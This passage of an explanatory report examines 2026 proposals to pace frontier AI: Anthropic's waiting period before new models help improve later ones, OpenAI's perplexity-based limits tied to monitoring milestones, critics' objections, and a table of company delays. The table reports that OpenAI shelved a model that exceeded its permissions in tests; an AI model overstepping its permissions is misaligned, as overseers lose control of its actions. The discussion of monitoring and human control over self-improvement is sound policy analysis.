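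One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much stronger model may help improve later ones. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a first, much shorter version. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control.

The comparison is better than it may look. During the wait, researchers still have the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If research runs at speed *v*₀ with the old model and *v*₁ with the new one, a wait of *w* days delays progress by

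*w* × (1 − *v*₀/*v*₁).

If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait delays the company's research by a little over one day. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days, and if it multiplies the speed by ten, the delay is nearly 13. The rule therefore slows a company only a little in ordinary times and most when a new model is a big leap. But the delay can never be longer than the wait, so the length of the wait matters a great deal.

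For the last element, the law could limit the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, or forbid them from training or deploying models above a certain capability level without matching safeguards. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the second approach and would let a regulator set the thresholds. Under that approach, a company that produced good safeguards quickly would hardly have to slow down, which is the point of pacing. How well this works would depend largely on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

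### Pachocki's limit on prediction

Applying a threshold also requires a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He had called for "extreme caution" in September, MyJoyOnline reports.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is on average, so a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal code. The second column below converts these scores back to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in this field.

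| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet reached: further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know which will appear at the score in the last row. He sees this uncertainty as a reason to set a limit based on a general score. A test for hacking can't detect a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of, but a general score may at least indicate that something new is likely. He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks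 AI could produce a large number of improvements to pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

He lists four weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure gains made after pre-training, including those from step-by-step reasoning. And some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach a perfect score and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that unknown minimum, a small improvement in score could mean a large gain in ability.

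The third weakness looks the most damaging. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A company close to a future limit could likewise put its effort into later stages of training. Combining perplexity with other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes, would help, but the limit would then depend heavily on those other evaluations.

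Comparison between companies may be easier to arrange. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data, with permission, and published a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because the two companies split text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief suggests a different unit for companies that split text differently. InfoCom notes that outsiders still can't verify OpenAI's figures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date.

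In its November statement, OpenAI presents shared standards as a way to protect careful companies from careless ones. It complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable rules. For the first threshold, it proposes testing whether people can still monitor the model. Unlike Amodei's essay, the statement includes no role for Congress and no penalty for a company that crosses a threshold anyway.

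### Too little, or too convenient

Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when only stopping is safe. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, but the actual delay would be six weeks if each generation doubled the speed of research. With the same doubling, waits of 90 days would delay progress by about nine months. That is a more serious proposal, but Anthropic hasn't adopted it.

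Mowshowitz supports most of the five elements but doubts that they would bind anyone. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed nothing. Evaluators can report only on what they see. According to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic didn't let METR assess how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That is the figure an outsider would most want when checking whether a company had used a delay as promised.

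Other critics think the proposals go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. The objection isn't quite fair, since Amodei's earlier policy essay proposed limits on the blocking power, but the worry is reasonable after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

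Le Pogam also says that large laboratories would write the rules and shut others out. UA.News reports that a leak in October strengthened critics' case by revealing a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. A company lobbyist promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's essay now says that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. One wouldn't expect either position from a firm trying to protect itself. The waiting period also applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back a leader more than a company catching up. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, while this argument is taking place in public.

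The suspicion about money is harder to settle. Some readers had called the September essay marketing for Anthropic's share listing on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion. Yet Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such sentences to avoid making promises, so this one needn't mean that the call was insincere. Still, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had changed its timeline. Whatever he intended, the public warning was hard to reconcile with the reassurance to investors.

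### Which ground for delay the companies used

The reasons that companies gave for their delays are strikingly alike.

| Developer and step | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds its largest training run (August) | A few weeks | Security and more safety tests |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation (September) | Not stated | Safety and security work |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Open-ended | The model exceeded its permissions in tests |
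| Meta delays Muse (before mid-September) | Not stated | Safety and security |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training (November) | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (by November) | Until it detects misuse better | Misuse |
| Anthropic adopts a wait before research use (November) | 14 days per frontier model | Keeping self-improvement under human control |

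Safety and security were the reasons in every row of the table. No developer said it was waiting because the public was divided or hadn't consented. Amodei and OpenAI both wrote that society should have a say, but neither made a public decision a condition for resuming work. In January, Anthropic will assess whether its own safety and security have improved enough, and it doesn't need anyone else's approval to decide.

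Developers treated hostility between states mainly as a reason to keep developing AI. Amodei's September essay made preserving the democracies' lead a key part of pacing, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. OpenAI said in a November statement that developers must continue to compete "commercially and nationally". A few individuals saw it differently. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

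Rivalry affected the delays indirectly, because foreign governments are among those who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic responded by isolating its computers and didn't propose waiting until relations with China improved.

These are only the stated reasons. A company that was short of chips or had a disappointing model would also have reason to cite safety. The incidents behind OpenAI's pauses are well documented, so its explanation is fairly credible. Outsiders have less evidence about Anthropic's six weeks.

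### Whether one company can slow down

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed something without an agreement, and none of them dropped out of the race as a result, so the claim that no company can slow down alone is false if taken literally. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before Amodei's announcement, but were up about 8% at $98.85 that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and the market may have been reacting to something else.

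The companies' defenders could answer that these delays were too short to use up an existing lead. The events of 2026 don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for six months. Rodriguez explains that executives don't want to find out because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and the best researchers. OpenAI says its September pause was costly, but without a figure nobody can tell whether a longer one would have ruined the company.

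The delays were also small compared with the acceleration they were meant to manage. METR estimates that Anthropic's research runs at twice its earlier speed. If that is right, the company would still have made 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate in a year, instead of 104, even if it had stopped all of its research for six weeks, which it did not. In Häggström's car analogy, that is roughly like slowing from 90 km/h to 80.

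Rivals matched the less demanding steps. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and Microsoft published a perplexity score within days of OpenAI doing so. Anthropic hadn't published one by then. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may have made publishing a score risky until 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's listing was due to end, so going public may have made it harder for the company to be open. No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's postponement, but Amodei announced it only on 30 November, which left them little time to respond. The decision in January will be a harder test, particularly if Google has released another model by then.
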